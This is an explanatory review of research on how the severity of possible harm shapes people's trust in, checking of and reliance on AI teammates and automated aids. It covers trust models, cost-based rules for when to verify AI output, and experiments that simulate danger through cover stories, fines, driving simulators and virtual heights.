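# How the severity of potential harm affects human trust in and reliance on AI teammates

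## What is meant by severity, trust, reliance and an AI teammate

Research on trust in AI teammates covers how people work with AI systems that do part of a shared job, and how far they let those systems act unchecked. Both may depend partly on the severity of the potential harm, meaning how bad the result would be if the system made a mistake. The research comes mostly from human factors, the field that studies how people operate machines, and much of its theory is drawn from work on trust between people in organisations.

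An AI assistant might go through a company's file server, decide which files are duplicates or out of date, and delete them. Or it might go through a patient's chart and propose a drug dose to the doctor. Both jobs involve reading records and making a judgement. If the assistant is wrong equally often in both, what should the person in charge do differently?

Most people would say the doctor should check the dose more carefully. It is harder to say whether the doctor should also *trust* the assistant less, because we are assuming it is just as good at the job.

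### Risk, severity and kinds of harm

Safety engineers keep risk and severity apart. In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), an international standard for machine designers, risk is a combination of two things: the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Severity is therefore only one part of risk. The definition leaves open how to combine the parts, but the simplest way is to multiply them:

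expected harm = probability of a mistake × severity of the harm

Two situations can then carry the same risk with very different severities. For example, an assistant that makes a $1,000 mistake once in 100 sessions has the same expected loss, $10 a session, as one that makes a $1 million mistake once in 100,000 sessions. After 100 sessions, a user of the first assistant has a 63% chance of having seen at least one mistake, while a user of the second has a chance of about 0.1%. The second user will almost certainly have seen no mistakes, but that record contains very little information about the $1 million mistake.

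"Stakes" is a broader term than either, because it covers what a person could gain as well as what they or others could lose.

The ISO definition is too narrow for AI assistants because it counts only physical injury and damage to health as harm. Under the 2010 standard, a deleted archive therefore has no severity. An earlier machinery standard, ISO (1999), also counted damage to property, and for AI teammates it makes sense to count lost data and money too. A draft successor to the 2010 standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), adds a reference to the "evolving behaviour" of applied AI in its clause on identifying hazards. The German standards body lists a draft, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), that was open for comment until September 2026.

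Once harm includes more than injury, size alone does not describe it well. The two versions of the assistant's job differ in at least five ways:

| | Files deleted by mistake | Wrong drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Size | From a few minutes' rework to the loss of a firm's records | From mild nausea to death |
| Reversibility | Complete if there is a backup, otherwise often none | Treatment may help, but death and some organ damage are permanent |
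| Who bears it | Usually the user or the employer, sometimes customers | The patient, who probably did not choose the assistant |
| How soon someone notices | When somebody next needs the file, which may be months later | Minutes to weeks, and staff may blame the illness |
| Moral weight | Usually low, higher if the files matter to other people's lives | High: bodily injury to someone in the doctor's care |

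An error that harms a patient can be easier to detect or correct than one that doesn't. A nurse may spot an overdose within the hour, while a missing contract can go unnoticed until a lawsuit. A slightly low dose is easier to correct than the purge of a server that nobody backed up. Who is harmed also matters, separately from how large the harm is. *Trust in what?* (2021), a paper on automated cars, reflects this by listing perceived risk to oneself and perceived risk to others among the factors that bear on a user's trust.

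An experiment that compares trust in a file-cleaning assistant with trust in a dosing assistant changes all five things at once, and probably also participants' ideas about what AI is good at. If trust differs between the two groups, severity is only one possible explanation.

### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a person or a machine. Much of the field now starts from this definition.

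The last few words of the definition make risk a condition of trust, since a person must be unsure how the system will perform and must have something to lose if it performs badly. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that without both conditions, certainty and control replace trust. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) reviewed the founding theories in *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* and reached much the same conclusion, that people need trust only where risk exists or where they perceive it. Someone who watches an assistant sort a folder of dummy files can judge its competence, but on this definition has little need to trust it. This makes trust difficult to study in the laboratory, where researchers have to make people feel that harm is possible without harming anyone.

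Trust is the attitude in a four-step chain that Lee and See borrow from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a doctor has seen the assistant propose fifty sensible doses (belief), feels that it will help (trust), plans to accept the next proposal (intention), and accepts it (reliance). Any step may fail to lead to the next. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, and cases where engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A person's confidence in their own skill also affects what they do.

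Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, classify this willingness as an intention, whereas Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Stites and colleagues warn that many questionnaires mix the two. This could matter a good deal in studies of severity. If a questionnaire included both "The system is competent" and "I would let the system decide," a doctor considering a dangerous drug could easily agree with the first and reject the second. A study that averages the two items might then report a fall in trust even though the doctor's view of the system had not changed.

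### Where risk enters: two models

Mayer and colleagues built their model for people at work. It has roughly four steps:

1. The person who might trust (the trustor) has some general readiness to trust others. They also judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Together these produce a level of trust.
2. The trustor perceives some level of risk in the situation. This covers possible gains and losses, but leaves out what the trustor believes about this particular partner, because trust already contains that.
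3. The trustor compares the two. If trust exceeds perceived risk, they take the risk, for example by handing an important account to an employee. If it does not, they keep the account.
4. The outcome feeds back into later judgements of the partner.

So perceived risk affects whether trust leads to action. The model predicts that moving from deleting files to calculating doses raises perceived risk but can leave trust unchanged. An administrator who lets the deletion run and a doctor who insists on recalculating the dose may therefore trust their assistants equally.

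Mayer and colleagues propose the comparison in step 3 for others to test. They give no common scale for trust and perceived risk, so a refusal to delegate could reflect low trust or high perceived risk, and a researcher has to measure both to tell which. Mayer and colleagues also hold that context can change how able or well-meaning the other party seems, so severity might affect trust itself as well as perceived risk.

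A model of trust between colleagues may not fit a machine. Mayer and colleagues meant it for trust in a partner who seems to act with a will of their own. By their account, a farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain takes a risk but does not trust the weather. Software falls somewhere between an employee and the weather. Kohn and colleagues still use the model for automation, but concede that benevolence and integrity carry over less cleanly than ability. They point to Lee and See's replacements: performance (how well the system works), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

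In *Trust in automation* (2015), a review of 127 studies from 2002 to 2013, Hoff and Bashir instead place risk within situational trust, one of three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, learned trust comes from experience of a system, and situational trust depends on the circumstances. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), a framework that draws on this model, lists risk level, workload and task difficulty among the environmental sources of situational trust.

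The two models therefore suggest different results for the same experiment. If risk works only as a threshold for action, higher severity should change what people do but not their trust ratings. If risk is part of situational trust, the ratings should change too. Stuck and colleagues offer a way to combine the models by dividing perceived risk into two types. In the few studies they found, perceived *situational* risk affected people's behaviour towards the automation, while perceived *relational* risk, roughly the danger people see in depending on a particular partner, had a strong negative relationship with trust. The division seems sensible, though it rests on limited research.

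### Reliance and compliance

Reliance, in the broad sense, is the behaviour of accepting a system's output, leaving the system in control, or not checking it. It is easier to observe than trust, but it does not reveal a person's reasons. Stites and colleagues note that two people can both choose to rely on a system when only one of them thinks it is trustworthy. For example, a doctor who accepts a dose suggested by a system may be convinced it is right, or may be short of time because other patients are waiting.

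Research on alarms uses *reliance* more narrowly. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer separated two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the system signals, and *reliance* is taking no precautions while it stays silent. A pharmacist complies by stopping a prescription because the software flagged it, and relies by dispensing one without checking it because the software did not flag it.

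Reasonable compliance and reliance depend on different properties of the system. For compliance, what counts is the chance that an alert is correct. For reliance, it is the chance that silence is correct. Suppose 1 prescription in 100 is dangerous, and the software flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Then:

- chance that a flagged prescription is dangerous = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%
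- chance that an unflagged prescription is safe = (0.95 × 0.99) / (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 99.95%

The same software is wrong five times out of six when it raises an alarm and almost never wrong when it does not. A single question about how much the pharmacist trusts it would miss this difference. Severity is not part of either calculation, but it matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether a 16% chance of harm is worth stopping for. That decision depends on how much harm a missed case would do and how much work a check takes.

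Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, rejected the idea that compliance and reliance each depend on a separate kind of trust. In their experiment, 88 people performed a flight task while a second system gave them signals. The system was 90% or 60% reliable, and it leaned towards either false alarms or misses. As expected, false alarms changed compliance and misses changed reliance. But trust helped to explain only the effect of false alarms on compliance, and the analysis favoured the view that trust played no part in the effect of misses on reliance. The researchers also placed participants in a high-risk or a low-risk group. When they analysed the components of trust separately, these linked the system's errors to behaviour only in the high-risk group. This fits the claim that trust needs something at stake, though one experiment with this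 many conditions is modest support for it.

### Calibration

*Overreliance* is following a system when it is wrong. In an example from Lee and See, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. *Underreliance* is rejecting a system when it is right, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused to use automated controllers. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for these failures.

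The goal is calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See plot trust against the system's capability. Trust is well calibrated along the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. They also describe resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions, so that a doctor might trust the assistant on antibiotics but not on blood thinners.

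Neither axis of that graph shows severity, which partly answers the question about the doctor. If the assistant is equally capable at both jobs, a well-calibrated person trusts it equally in both, but can still check the dose and let the deletion run unchecked. The answer is only partial because "capability" is vague. Two assistants can each be wrong 1% of the time, one by a rounding error and the other by a factor of ten, and few doctors would call them equally capable.

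Appropriate reliance also depends on more than the AI's accuracy. According to *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US National Academies expert committee, a person may reasonably rely on an AI that does a task worse than they would, if this frees their attention for something more important.

### What "teammate" adds to "tool"

An AI teammate is an AI system that shares a task and a goal with a person and does part of the work itself. Unlike a spell-checker, which only marks words for the writer to check, the file-server assistant decides what to delete and deletes it. The administrator may learn the details later or not at all.

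The National Academies committee stresses that team members have a good deal of autonomy and do not fully control one another, so coordination has to emerge as they work. Their goals can also diverge. An AI that performs well might still lose people's trust because it acts on more information than they can see and seems to be pursuing a different goal. The committee therefore thinks reliance and compliance are too narrow to measure trust in a team, and wants researchers to study cooperation too, such as whether one member gives something up to help another.

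By this standard the dosing assistant is barely a teammate, because it only advises and leaves the doctor to act. The two versions of the job therefore differ in who takes the final step as well as in severity. Real deployments often differ in the same way, since organisations tend to give software more autonomy where mistakes do little harm.

Much of the available evidence comes from studies of decision aids, vehicles and robots rather than teammates in the full sense. Kohn and colleagues give typical examples: bag-screening tools, autopilots, self-driving functions in cars, health decision aids, and route planners for simulated convoys under threat of attack. In most of these, one operator supervises a machine. Kohn and colleagues distinguish this from a team whose human and machine members have separate roles and depend on each other's work. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing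 trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that the older findings still apply because AI is a further stage of automation. That is reasonable for basic matters such as how people react to false alarms, but less safe for systems that choose their own steps. An administrator who has handed a file server over to such a system may not know what it is about to do, whereas an operator watching an autopilot has a rough idea.

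## How severity should affect checking and reliance: a cost model

How much the doctor or the administrator should check the assistant's work depends on the time and effort a check takes and the harm it is likely to prevent. Calculating how much an imaginary careful decision maker would check gives a standard for judging what people do in experiments.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the AI makes a mistake with probability p, and a mistake that nobody catches costs L. L is the severity of the harm, in the same units as the cost of the person's time. A check costs c and catches a share d of the mistakes. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L, because the person pays for the check every time and some mistakes still get through. The check is therefore worth making when

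p × d × L > c

Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time (p = 0.05), and a check that takes two minutes (c = 2) catches 80% of its mistakes (d = 0.8). The check is worth doing if the loss from a mistake, L, exceeds 2 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 50 minutes. If rewriting a lost draft takes 30 minutes, the user does better to skip the check and occasionally rewrite a draft. An injury to a patient is far worse than the loss of 50 minutes, so the doctor should check the dose, even though the AI is equally reliable in both cases.

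If this is the only check available, a careful person's behaviour changes only when L crosses 50. They would not check more if L rose from 5 to 40, because the check is a waste of time at both levels. They also would not check more if L rose from 500 to 5,000, because they would already be checking. An experiment may therefore find no effect of severity because both of the levels it used were on the same side of the threshold.

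When people can choose how thoroughly to check, checking should increase more gradually with severity. Suppose a further check takes six more minutes and raises the share of mistakes caught from 80% to 95%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the further check is worthwhile when 0.05 × 0.15 × L > 6, which means the loss from a missed mistake, L, must exceed 800 minutes. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the same kind of step-by-step rule for chains of AI agents that check each other's work.

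The simple rule assumes that a mistake costs nothing to fix once someone has caught it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, drop this assumption. In their model, a worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand, which takes effort and may also fail. The net benefit of checking is then:

AI error rate × share caught × (loss avoided × chance the worker succeeds − cost of redoing) − cost of checking

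If redoing the task costs 10 and works 90% of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 50 to about 67.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to these costs and benefits. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Participants followed wrong answers less often when the AI's explanations were easier to check. In one experiment with 114 people, they also followed wrong answers less often when a correct answer earned more money. That experiment varied a reward rather than a harm, so it doesn't show whether people check more when somebody could get hurt.

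Skipping a check is not always overreliance. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested language models on 74 scenarios in which they could test a partner, at a cost, before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them. In one scenario the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran it. It can also be hard to tell whether people have good reason to skip checks. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed clinicians who draft documents with generative AI and found an average verification rate of 70%, but the researchers could not tell whether the clinicians were sensibly concentrating on the riskier passages or had become complacent.

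### Choosing between the person and the AI

The doctor could also ignore the assistant and work out the dose alone. Suppose the doctor makes a mistake with probability q, and a mistake costs L whoever makes it. The AI is the better choice when

p × L < q × L, which is the same as p < q

The harm from a mistake, L, cancels out when we compare the AI's expected loss with the doctor's. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the doctor 8%, the AI should decide, whether a mistake means a headache or a death. Severity alone is then a reason to check more, but not to prefer the human. Many people prefer a human expert in grave matters, which on these assumptions is right only if the expert makes fewer mistakes.

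Doing the task oneself also takes effort, and this brings severity back in a limited way. In a model by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, a correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs β, and solving the task without the AI costs λ in effort. A person who is right with probability a should accept the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is at least

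a − λ / (1 + β)

This assumes that the AI's stated confidence is accurate. For a person who is right 95% of the time, with an effort cost of 0.5, the required confidence is 70% if a mistake costs 1 and 94.5% if it costs 99. At the lower severity, the saved effort justifies using an AI that is noticeably less accurate than the person. As mistakes become more serious, the required confidence rises towards the person's own 95% accuracy but never exceeds it. So someone who rejects an AI that is right 97% of the time because the matter is too serious is not following this model.

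Some psychological models of reliance leave out severity. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes one by Gao and Lee in which a person's preference for automation is their trust in it minus their confidence in themselves. An older model in the same review includes the payoffs by comparing the expected utility of automation with that of manual control.

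Severity cancels out only if both parties' mistakes are equally harmful. If the AI errs 2% of the time with an average harm of 500, and the doctor errs 5% of the time with an average harm of 100, their expected losses are 10 and 5, so the doctor is the better choice despite making more mistakes.

### When misses and false alarms cost different amounts

Mistakes about a warning come in two types with very different costs. A pharmacist who dispenses a dangerous prescription has made a miss, and one who holds back a safe prescription has raised a false alarm. If correct decisions cost nothing and q is now the probability that the prescription is dangerous, dispensing has an expected cost of q × C_miss and holding has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false alarm. Holding is better when

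q > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The pharmacist should then hold a prescription that is 98% likely to be safe.

In the earlier example of prescription software, where 1 prescription in 100 is dangerous, a flagged prescription has a 16% chance of being dangerous and an unflagged one about 0.05%. If the pharmacist has no other information, the best response depends on the ratio of the two costs:

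| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Flagged prescription | Unflagged prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 5 | Dispense | Dispense |
| About 5 to 1,900 | Hold | Dispense |
| Above about 1,900 | Hold | Hold |

The pharmacist has the same beliefs about the software in every row, so their decisions to accept or reject its advice differ only because the costs differ. An observer could easily mistake this for distrust when the pharmacist ignores an alert in the top row or ignores the absence of an alert in the bottom row.

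This threshold comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to decide whether a signal is present when the evidence is noisy. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, apply the theory to a person who has some evidence of their own as well as an aid's warning. In their version, the person acts when the evidence is strong enough, and the required strength is

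odds against danger × (C_false alarm / C_miss)

The "strength" of evidence here means the probability of seeing it if there is danger, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is not. The prescription software gives an alert for 95% of dangerous prescriptions and 5% of safe ones, so an alert has a strength of 19. An alert should therefore divide the strength the pharmacist requires of other evidence by 19, and silence should multiply it by 19. If a miss becomes ten times as harmful, the required strength falls to a tenth in both cases, so the ratio between them stays the same.

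Meyer and Kuchar use the gap between a person's two thresholds, with and without an alert, to represent how much the person trusts the aid. This gap offers a way to separate the effects of costs and trust. If greater severity makes people more cautious with flagged and unflagged cases in the same proportion, costs alone can explain the change. If severity changes the gap, people are giving the aid a different weight. To measure this, a researcher would need many decisions from each participant and a good record of the other information they could see.

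People do not follow the formula closely. According to Meyer and Kuchar, many experiments have found that people adjust their thresholds too little when the probabilities or payoffs change, an effect called "sluggish beta". People also tend to give too much weight to worthless aids and too little to good ones. A weak effect of severity in an experiment could be another instance of sluggish beta.

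*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which student navigators used an aid to avoid ship collisions. The aid was 87% reliable, but the students followed it only 71% of the time. When they complied, ships passed more than twice as far apart. A navigator who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, and has no better method, should follow all of them. In the paper's two newer experiments, participants' trust ratings had a fairly low correlation with their compliance, which is another reason not to treat compliance as a measure of trust.

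Unequal costs also affect the choice between person and machine. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion for deciding which should detect failures. It compares the expected value of using each, based on their rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of the outcomes, and the prior probability of a failure. Suppose a pharmacist working alone would miss 20% of dangerous prescriptions and hold back 1% of safe ones, while software would miss fewer but raise more false alarms. In this example, the software has the lower expected cost once a miss costs more than about 26 times as much as a false alarm. More severe harm can therefore favour the machine if it makes a miss more costly relative to a false alarm, but multiplying both costs by ten would not change the choice.

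### Where the model breaks down

The calculations so far assume that the decision maker knows p. In practice they have to estimate it, and this is hardest when the harm is severe. If L is 100,000 in the checking example, skipping the check is right only if the AI errs less than once in 40,000 uses. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, a user would need a record of about 120,000 uses without a mistake. A hundred uses without a mistake would rule out only error rates above about 3%. The more severe the harm, the more evidence a person therefore needs before they stop checking, even though severity doesn't change the error rate.

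The rate can also change. Tan and colleagues describe automation whose reliability falls without any explicit sign, so operators have to infer the fall from a few scattered errors. Checking then has a benefit that the simple rule leaves out, because each check also helps operators estimate p for later decisions.

Some checks cannot catch the error. For example, a doctor who recalculates a dose from a chart with the wrong body weight will get the same wrong answer as the assistant. Huang and colleagues illustrate how low d might be with data on one clinician who read 38 cases. The clinician was fully correct in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone was fully correct in 36.8%. Under their model, these results imply that the clinician detected only 9.3% of the AI's errors. The estimate is fragile because 36.8% and 39.5% differ by a single case. But if d were 0.093, the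 checking threshold in the example would rise from 50 to about 430. Checking would still be worthwhile for a serious injury, but it would leave about 91% of the expected harm in place. The rule shows whether a check is worth making, but not whether the AI is safe enough to use afterwards.

Expected cost is a good guide when losses average out over many decisions, but irreversible harm can prevent that, as when a patient dies or a firm goes bankrupt. When harm is reversible, people can also check after the event. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, an administrator can let the deletion run and wait for complaints. An injection can't be undone, so any check has to come first.

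People may also reasonably be risk-averse. Suppose a check costs 2 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a loss of 1,500. Its expected benefit is only 1.5, but a cautious person might check anyway, just as people buy insurance. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* models such attitudes in human-AI teams with cumulative prospect theory, in which people typically feel losses more than equal gains and give small probabilities too much weight. In simulations, an AI agent that adapted to its partner's attitude to risk coordinated better than one that assumed a rational partner.

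Risk aversion does not justify preferring a human. If a human's mistakes and an AI's cause the same harm, even a very cautious person should prefer whichever is less likely to cause it. But they might still choose a doctor with a known error rate over an AI whose error rate is uncertain.

Because of personal liability, the person deciding whether to check may face a different L from everyone else. Suppose an uncaught error means a loss of 5,000 for a hospital but only 40 for the doctor. If the threshold for checking is 50, the doctor gains nothing by checking, although the hospital would want the check. Huang and colleagues show that workers can delegate more to an AI than their employer would want, even when they have no bias or false beliefs about it. One remedy they examine is to reward verification directly when the employer can observe it.

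Liability can also make people rely less on AI. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) points out that people may be held fully legally responsible for an outcome they had little power to change. If a doctor expects more blame for following a wrong AI than for making the same mistake alone, L no longer cancels for the doctor, though it still does for the patient. Rejecting the AI may then be the safest choice for the doctor, even when the AI makes fewer mistakes than the doctor.

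## How experiments make people feel that harm is at stake

The cost model describes how a careful person would respond to more severe harm. To test how real people respond, researchers would ideally compare how often two groups check the same AI's work when its mistakes injure somebody in one group and cause a nuisance in the other, but no ethics committee would allow this. Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025) point out in *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* that even experiments with money usually offer stakes too low to stir strong emotions. Volunteers can also normally leave at any time without penalty, which limits how threatening any experiment can be.

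Researchers therefore simulate severe harm, using methods that range from written stories about someone else in danger to virtual scenes in which participants stand above a drop.

### Cover stories

The cheapest method is to tell participants that a bad decision will hurt someone. A story can present any harm, including the death of other people, more easily than any other method can. But participants lose nothing whatever they choose, so the experiment shows how people act when playing a role. Some may also act cautiously because they guess they are supposed to when the story is serious.

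Perkins and colleagues (2010), in *Designing for Human-Centered Systems*, gave participants an automated route-planning aid and varied the driving hazards in the cover story to make the trip seem more or less dangerous. Participants relied on the aid less when the risk was high.

In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, 2011), forty people chose routes for a military convoy with help from an automated map and a human aid, whose recommendations conflicted. The potential for attack was low, moderate or high. Participants followed the human less in the more dangerous scenarios, which suggests that they relied on the map more. Their stated intentions to rely on one or the other did not differ.

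These two results are compatible because Perkins and colleagues looked at whether people would follow automation, while Lyons and Stokes looked at whether they would choose to follow a person or a map. Someone in danger could become warier of both the person and the map and still prefer the map.

The convoy result also has a simpler explanation than a general preference for machines. The human aid gave no reasons for his advice, and in the high-risk scenario his route always went against the map's record of past attacks. Most people would hesitate if a colleague told them, without saying why, to take the road where the most bombs had gone off. The scenarios also differed in the potential for attack, so they varied the probability of harm more clearly than its severity.

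*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) raises similar doubts about the human aid's consistency and the small sample, and reports an online version of the convoy task with 126 students. The map favoured the route with the fewest past bombings and the least enemy territory beside it. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route based on separate information. Each student chose one route, then rated their trust in both sources, their workload and, in a single question, how risky the situation was.

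Students who perceived more risk reported more trust in the officer. Each standard deviation increase in perceived risk went with a 0.23 standard deviation increase in trust, after controlling for workload and general readiness to trust. Perceived risk did not predict trust in the map. A companion paper, *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016), reports the same students' route choices. They followed the officer slightly more often than the map, but the difference was not significant, and reliance did not vary significantly with perceived risk.

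Pearson and colleagues' finding is weak evidence against the earlier one, though they present the two as a direct contrast. Every student saw the same scenario, so the study did not vary the risk. The students also rated the risk last, and those who found the officer convincing may have judged the danger to be greater as a result. The companion paper says Lyons and Stokes found increased *trust* in automation, but what changed in their experiment was behaviour.

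Students may also imagine an ambush less vividly than soldiers do. *Leading the Convoy* compared the students with 29 special operations personnel. The personnel were 38 years old on average and the students 19, so any difference between the groups could reflect age or training as well as a sense of danger.

### Longer sessions and lost money

Experimenters can create a small but real consequence by threatening to keep participants longer. In the flight-task experiment on false alarms and misses, Chancey and colleagues told the high-risk group that poor performance would extend the session without extra pay.

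Sato and colleagues (2020) warned one of two groups that poor performers would have to repeat the experiment. Participants worked with an aid that gathered and analysed information but did not choose an action for them. The warned group perceived substantially more risk, but the warning had no overall effect on trust ratings, task performance or how participants divided their attention. The warned group reported slightly more trust only when workload was high, perhaps because the aid was more useful to people who were busy and wanted to avoid repeating the experiment.

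The threat of a repeat session did change perceived risk, so participants ignoring it is unlikely to explain the null result. But a repeat session is only a nuisance, and people might react quite differently to a serious harm. The threat also applied to poor performance from any cause, including the participant's own mistakes, so it raised the stakes of the whole task rather than specifically making the aid's mistakes more harmful.

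Money gives researchers finer control because they can set the exact size of a loss. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, gave 30 people $50 each and told them they would lose either $10 or $40 if they scored too low. In a seven-minute air-defence game, the participant and an autonomous teammate each commanded four drones and had their own zone to defend. Participants could also enter the teammate's zone and destroy enemies there, which Shaw treated as a sign of low trust.

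The scoring gives a rough standard for when to intervene. The participant gained 50 points if the teammate destroyed a major enemy in its own zone, gained only 30 for destroying it there personally, and lost 30 if it got through. If p is the chance that the teammate succeeds, and an intervention always works, leaving the enemy to the teammate is better when

50p − 30(1 − p) > 30

which means p > 75%. The points for minor enemies give the same threshold. An intervention also takes drones away from the participant's own zone, so in practice a somewhat less reliable teammate would still deserve to be left alone.

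The size of the fine does not appear in this calculation, yet participants who could lose $40 intervened more than those who could lose $10. They let fewer enemies through but did not score significantly higher, probably because kills in the teammate's zone earned less. Shaw concludes that people may rely too little on automation when the risk is high, and so make extra work for themselves. That seems plausible, but people facing a larger fine may have worked harder everywhere without thinking any differently of the teammate. *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a dissertation that also compared trust in an autonomous teammate under low and high risk, reports mixed findings on whether trust falls as risk rises.

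Money has further limits as a stand-in for harm. Shaw's participants received the $50 at the start, so even the worst result left them $10 richer. Lost money can also be replaced, unlike a patient's life. And a decision about money may reflect a person's appetite for risk more than their trust. Shaw notes that economists have raised this objection to their own trust games, in which one player decides how much money to send to another.

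### Driving simulators

In a driving simulator, the apparent danger is to the participant's own body, and most adults already know what a crash could do. The task also resembles everyday driving. In *How Can I Trust You?*, for example, 40 licensed drivers with little or no experience of automated driving completed a low-risk drive and a high-risk drive of about 15 minutes each. A third drive included an automation failure near the beginning or the end. The researchers did not tell drivers about the system's limitations, to see how people adapted without preparation.

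Drivers seem to register danger while automation is in control. *How do drivers perceive risks during automated driving scenarios* (Perello March, 2023) combined drivers' own ratings with a measure of blood oxygen in the brain. Both rose as traffic gradually became more complex and further when a hazard appeared, even though the drivers were generally inclined to trust the automation.

It is less clear what kind of risk participants perceived. Heavy traffic makes a collision more likely and the driving harder, but it may not make the collision worse. A cleaner test of severity would keep the traffic the same and change what the car might hit, such as a foam barrier in one drive and a cyclist in another.

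Studies on real roads expose people to real danger, but researchers have less control over it. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla with driving support while researchers recorded their ratings, behaviour and physiology. The researchers could not ethically increase the danger for half the drivers, so they had to compare the conditions and events that arose in traffic.

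### Virtual heights

Virtual reality can make people feel that they are about to fall while they stand safely on a laboratory floor. In *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research*, Hoesterey and Onnasch (2021) used this effect to build ViRTRAS, the Virtual Reality Testbed for Risk and Automation Studies.

The participant is an operator on another planet who travels in a small capsule to repair a transmitter. To reach it, they have to walk along a ramp. The planet has seven atmospheric conditions, six of which damage the ramp unless the operator coats it with the right alloy. The work goes as follows:

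1. The participant works out the current condition from four instrument readings. An automated aid may narrow down the options or give a full diagnosis.
2. They mix and apply an alloy, if the ramp needs one.
3. They walk out, reset the transmitter by hand and return to the capsule.

If participants choose wrongly, the ramp cracks and gives a warning. If they do not get back quickly enough, the ramp breaks and they fall for 1.5 seconds before the scene turns white. The testbed directly measures verification by recording which readings they opened before walking out.

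The low-risk and high-risk conditions differ only in altitude. In a later experiment, the ramp was either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. A wrong diagnosis affects the ramp in the same way at both heights, so the design comes close to varying only the severity of harm. Participants still know that they cannot be hurt, but they can see and hear what a mistake would lead to.

In the validation study, Hoesterey and Onnasch found medium to large effects of altitude on subjective and objective measures of perceived risk. This is good evidence that the higher ramp feels more dangerous, but it doesn't show that the feeling matches a pilot's or a surgeon's. The physical response to virtual heights also varies between studies, with heart rate rising in some and staying the same or even falling in others.

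Besides making the potential harm seem more severe, a frightening height could make people walk more carefully or distract them while they read the instruments. The most frightened people are also missing from the data, because researchers exclude people with a clinical fear of heights for ethical reasons, and one participant in a ViRTRAS experiment quit after first seeing the drop.

The threatened harm also falls on the participant. People who fear for their own bodies may act differently from people protecting someone else, such as a doctor checking a dose.

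Immersion does not guarantee useful results. In *Red or blue door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual maze with an autonomous drone. So few of them followed the drone's advice that the researchers could not run their planned analyses. The psychologist Artur Domurat argues that immersion is worthwhile only if the person's viewpoint, the emotions of the situation or its social context are part of the decision under study. A simple points game is therefore enough to test whether people respond to losing points in the way the model predicts, but researchers need a frightening situation to test whether fear changes how much people check the AI.

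### Confounds

A confound is something that changes along with severity and could explain the result instead. The most common one is the probability of harm. The convoy scenarios with more potential for attack and the simulated drives with more hazards both have this problem. If people check more in them, they may be responding to the higher chance of harm, so the experiment does not show how they would respond to a worse but equally likely harm.

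Task difficulty often rises along with the severity of harm. In *The Effects of Task Difficulty and Stress on Trust*, Monroe and Vangsness (2022) used easier and harder mazes to test whether difficulty itself affects trust. In the student convoy study, people who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. An experiment that makes the dangerous version of a task harder could therefore find lower trust even if severity had no effect.

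The subject area can also change, as when one group deletes files and another calculates drug doses. Pay causes a similar problem if the high-severity group reads a more serious story and can also earn a larger bonus, because any extra checking could come from concern about the harm or from wanting the money.

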